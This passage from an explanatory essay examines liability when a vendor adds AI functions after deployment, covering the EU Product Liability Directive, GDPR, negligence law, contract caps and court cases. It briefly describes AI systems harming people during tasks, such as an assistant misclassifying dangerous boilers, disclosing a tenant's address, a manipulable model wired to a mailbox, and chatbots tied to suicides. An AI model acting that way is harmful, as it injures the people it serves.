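|---|---|
| The firm's update closed requests by default, and the association left it on | The firm |
| The same, but the cause was a defective model from another developer | The firm and the model's developer, each for the full amount |
| The association had put its own name on the assistant as if it were the maker | The association as well as the firm |
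| The association attached an unapproved tool that closed requests | Probably the association, if the change was substantial, and the tool's maker if the tool was defective |
| The assistant revealed her address to a stranger, but she suffered no injury or damage to property | Nobody; she would need another law |

### Products already in use

The new EU rules apply to products first supplied after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). Products first supplied earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

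A large enough update may bring an older product under the new rules. The Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, and a modification made by software update as supplied on the day of the change. If the repairs assistant went on sale in March 2026 and gained the power to close requests in January 2027, the tenant could argue that the new rules covered it. The firm could reply that the Directive applies only to products "placed on the market" after the cut-off, a phrase that normally refers to first supply. The tenant's reading fits the Directive's purpose better, but the courts will have to decide.

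EU countries also have to write the Directive into national law, and several are late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, dated the German parliament's vote on the new product liability law to 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the law had passed. The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) explained to consumers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026)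 in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a company. The courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The Directive mostly bars countries from adopting stricter or looser rules, but it leaves some choices open. Finland, for example, will keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That could matter if a new AI function fails in ways its developer did not expect.

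Northern Ireland must also adopt the Directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not clearly cover software supplied online.

### Harm that the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation but organisations cannot. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss, privacy breaches or discrimination, which are among the most likely harms from memory, mailbox access and hiring tools. JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the Directive does not shift such losses to the seller.

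For privacy breaches, Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation from the controller or the processor. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The housing association could argue that it never instructed the firm to remember anything. But under standard data protection terms, including Microsoft's in 2025, the customer's configuration of features counts as part of its instructions. Leaving a default on may amount to an instruction, which is another reason to choose "off" explicitly.

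National negligence law covers many other harms. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that each company involved must do what is possible and reasonable to prevent harm, given how much control it has. They cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them. By the same reasoning, a deployer that receives complaints about a new function cannot leave it running just because the deployer never requested the function.

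Under negligence law, the injured person usually has to prove fault, which is hard when several companies contributed to the product. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among AI companies.

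Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist parties split over the issue in October. Socialists and Greens want new liability rules, and one Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her concern about adding more regulation is reasonable, but the AI Act mainly sets duties and fines, so a rejected job applicant would still need another law to get compensation.

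### Matching "new provider" with "new manufacturer"

Hacker and Holweg propose that a company that modifies an AI system enough to become its new provider under the EU's AI Act should also count as its new manufacturer under the Directive, provided the company meets the Directive's other conditions.

They reach this result in two steps. Under the Directive, product safety law determines what counts as a substantial modification. Both the EU's general rules on consumer products and the AI Act could supply the definition, but the AI Act is more specific to AI, so its definition should take priority, which would leave companies with one test instead of two.

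This works well for a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, but less well for a general assistant, which has no conformity assessment to compare a change with. A court would probably have to use the Directive's own two-part test instead, which at least includes whether the hazard has changed.

Hacker and Holweg focus mainly on customers that alter a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for an alteration at more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Hacker and Holweg would also consider whether the alteration creates or increases a major risk. They would usually treat a new system prompt as minor, but connecting a model to sensitive documents, such as nuclear safety data, could be substantial even though it involves no training. This fits the retrieval experiments described earlier.

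If the vendor makes the change, it simply remains both provider and manufacturer.

### Testing the old and new versions together

Hacker and Holweg suggest deciding who caused a harm by running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the company that modified it is responsible. If the original does so too, its provider is responsible. Both companies may be liable if the modification made an existing problem worse.

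The same method could help settle a dispute over a vendor's update. Suppose an expert sends 1,000 messages about dangerous boilers to both versions of the repairs assistant. The old version wrongly marks 2 as routine, and the new one wrongly marks 30. The difference is 2.8 percentage points, about five times the standard error of roughly 0.56 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparing the system before and after a change can mislead if the harm comes from a combination of causes. For example, an old model that was always easy to manipulate does no damage until someone connects it to a mailbox. The comparison would make the connection look like the only cause, even though a more resistant model might have prevented the harm. The expert would also need to test a different model with the mailbox connected.

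More fundamentally, the old version may no longer exist. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit original copies of their models, and a companion register where companies would record the main features of their modified versions. If a developer deposited nothing, a new law could let courts presume that its model was at fault. The developer could rebut the presumption with documents, or by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement.

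Joining the repository would not be fully voluntary, since developers who stayed out would face a legal penalty. Developers of closed models would also worry about theft. For capability expansions, storing the model alone would not be enough. A vendor could more easily keep a dated record of the product's memory, tools and approval settings, and a working copy of each recent version for use in disputes.

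### What courts outside the EU have decided

No leading case in the United States or another common-law country appears to have settled who is liable for harm from a function that a vendor added after the customer adopted the product. Several cases are relevant to parts of the question.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a deployer could expect the same treatment if a feature its vendor added later gave customers false information, because customers see only the deployer's website. A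 deployer that tested regularly and received no notice of the change would have a better defence, because the standard was reasonable care.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange broke its contract by reversing trades that followed an unnoticed fault in its software. Quoine, the exchange, had changed some passwords without updating related software, so its program stopped receiving outside prices. A customer's automated program then sold ether for about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the customer had exploited a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. The ruling suggests that a company bears the consequences of faults in its own automated systems. It is a weaker guide to vendor updates, because Quoine controlled the software and the programs, unlike a language model, followed fixed rules.

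The FTC held a deployer responsible for a supplier's technology in its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that the company had failed to test the system's accuracy or monitor it after deployment. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using such technology. The allegation about monitoring would apply equally to a function added later, but the case was settled, so no court ruled on liability.

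*Mobley v. Workday* comes closest to answering this question. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him and other applicants. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In July 2025 the judge expanded the group of possible claimants to include applicants screened with HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired after the lawsuit began, and told Workday to identify the customers that had enabled those features. A vendor may therefore have to answer in an existing lawsuit for features it added later. These procedural rulings did not decide whether Workday or its customers had discriminated.

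Some American plaintiffs are also using product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after he had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in early 2026. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, parents who blame ChatGPT for their son's death list its memory feature among the alleged design defects. OpenAI denies responsibility. A ruling that accepted the parents' argument about memory would matter a great deal for features added after deployment, but neither case involves a business that deployed the chatbot to its own customers.

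### How contracts cap the vendor's liability

A vendor's standard terms usually limit what a business customer can recover. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally capped liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. Several large vendors promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output, subject to conditions, but they generally do not offer the same protection for an agent's mistakes, such as sending the wrong email.

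Under the Directive, these caps do not limit an injured person's claim. The tenant with carbon monoxide poisoning could claim her full loss from the software firm, regardless of the firm's contract with the association. In Britain, a company cannot exclude by contract its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other limits in its standard terms must be reasonable.

The cap matters most when the injured person sues the deployer. Suppose the association pays the firm €24,000 a year, and a court orders the association to pay the tenant €300,000 for negligently ignoring complaints about the function. If the cap applies to the association's claim against the firm, the association can recover at most €24,000, and it or its insurer must pay the other €276,000.

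Liability caps can also undo a fair division of responsibility. Hacker and Holweg argue that a deployer that compensates someone for discrimination by an unmodified model should be able to recover the full amount from the model's provider. If a cap applies to that claim, the deployer may still bear most of the cost.

A deployer negotiating with a smaller vendor should ask for a higher liability cap, or no cap, for harm from functions that the vendor switches on without the deployer's written acceptance. The vendor could avoid this risk by leaving new functions off. The deployer should also ask its insurer whether the policy covers automated actions by a product that the deployer approved only as a text assistant.

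### The case for making the vendor responsible

The vendor decides what to add, when to release it, and whether to turn it on. It has the test results, can examine the design, and can withdraw a bad update from every customer at once.

The vendor can also usually prevent the harm more cheaply than the deployer can. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could most cheaply have avoided it. If 5,000 customers each spend half a day testing a new function for the same basic faults, the testing takes 2,500 working days in total. The vendor might find most of those faults in 20 days and spread the cost across all its customers.

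Holding the vendor responsible would also change its incentives. Turning a new capability on by default brings the vendor more users, while the deployer bears much of the risk. If the vendor had to pay for the resulting harm, it would have a stronger reason to wait for the deployer's agreement before turning the capability on.

### The case for making the deployer responsible

The deployer knows how it uses the product and whom it affects. A mailbox connection may be harmless for a florist but dangerous for a women's refuge, where one leaked address could get someone killed. The vendor may not know which customers face such risks, and could not design every function for the most dangerous use without making the product worse for everyone else.

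The deployer also chose to put an automated system between itself and the people it serves, and it saves money by doing so. It can keep a person in charge of urgent requests, watch for complaints and turn functions off. If it never had to pay for harm, it would have less reason to do any of this. The people affected usually deal only with the deployer, and should not have to work out which of several companies released an update.

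A deployer has a good excuse for harm from a function it did not request if the harm occurs on the first day. After six months of using the function, that excuse is poor, because the deployer has had time to find out what the function does and has probably benefited from it.

### How they could share the duty

The vendor and the deployer control different things, so their duties can differ. The vendor should answer for whether the function works safely in the uses it advertises or could reasonably foresee. The deployer should answer for where it uses the function, whom it exposes to the risk and how it responds to warnings. If both are at fault, the injured person should be able to recover the full amount from either company, and the companies should then divide the cost between themselves.

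The division of risk could also change over time. The vendor should bear nearly all the risk of the new function until it has given the deployer clear notice and a real chance to refuse. Once the deployer has accepted the function, or knowingly kept using it, the deployer should take on more of the risk from its own use. Notice should count only if it explains what the function can do and how to turn it off, so that vendors cannot transfer risk by publishing thousands of release notes.

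When duties are shared, each company may assume that the other has done the testing, and lawyers may spend years arguing about who knew what. A small deployer may also have to pay for the harm first and then try to recover the money from a much larger vendor. Sharing duties still seems better than placing them all on one side, provided that the contract names who tests what and its liability cap does not undo that division.

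### Staying just under a legal threshold

Any rule that depends on a threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examine "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, so companies have a real incentive to avoid it. Their examples are mostly predictions, because they found little documentation of such conduct under the Act.

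A vendor might define a product's purpose narrowly, knowing that customers will use it more widely and may then become providers themselves under Article 25(1) of the AI Act. Or it might present an education tool as a general-purpose product that happens to be useful in schools.

Deployers could do something similar with technical changes. Yew and colleagues suggest that a deployer might change a model's behaviour with written instructions instead of further training, because instructions look less like a substantial modification even if the effect is the same. Hacker and Holweg's test would catch some of these cases, because it also depends on whether the change creates a major risk.

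Capability expansions offer further opportunities for avoision. A vendor could split a large change into small updates, or have the customer turn on the new capability so that the customer appears to have made the change. A deployer could call a ranking of job applicants a "summary". The Directive is harder to avoid this way than the AI Act, because a court looks at the product's safety and reasonably foreseeable use, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by relabelling a function. But the Directive covers too few kinds of harm to deter avoision in hiring or data protection.

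Some deployers stay below a threshold without dodging the law. If the housing association refuses a mailbox connection to avoid heavier duties, the threshold has worked, because tenants also avoid the risk. The concern is a company that relabels a function without reducing its risk. To catch this, Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments. Assessing every update would be expensive, but a regulator could require assessments only for functions that access sensitive data or act without approval, whatever the company calls them.
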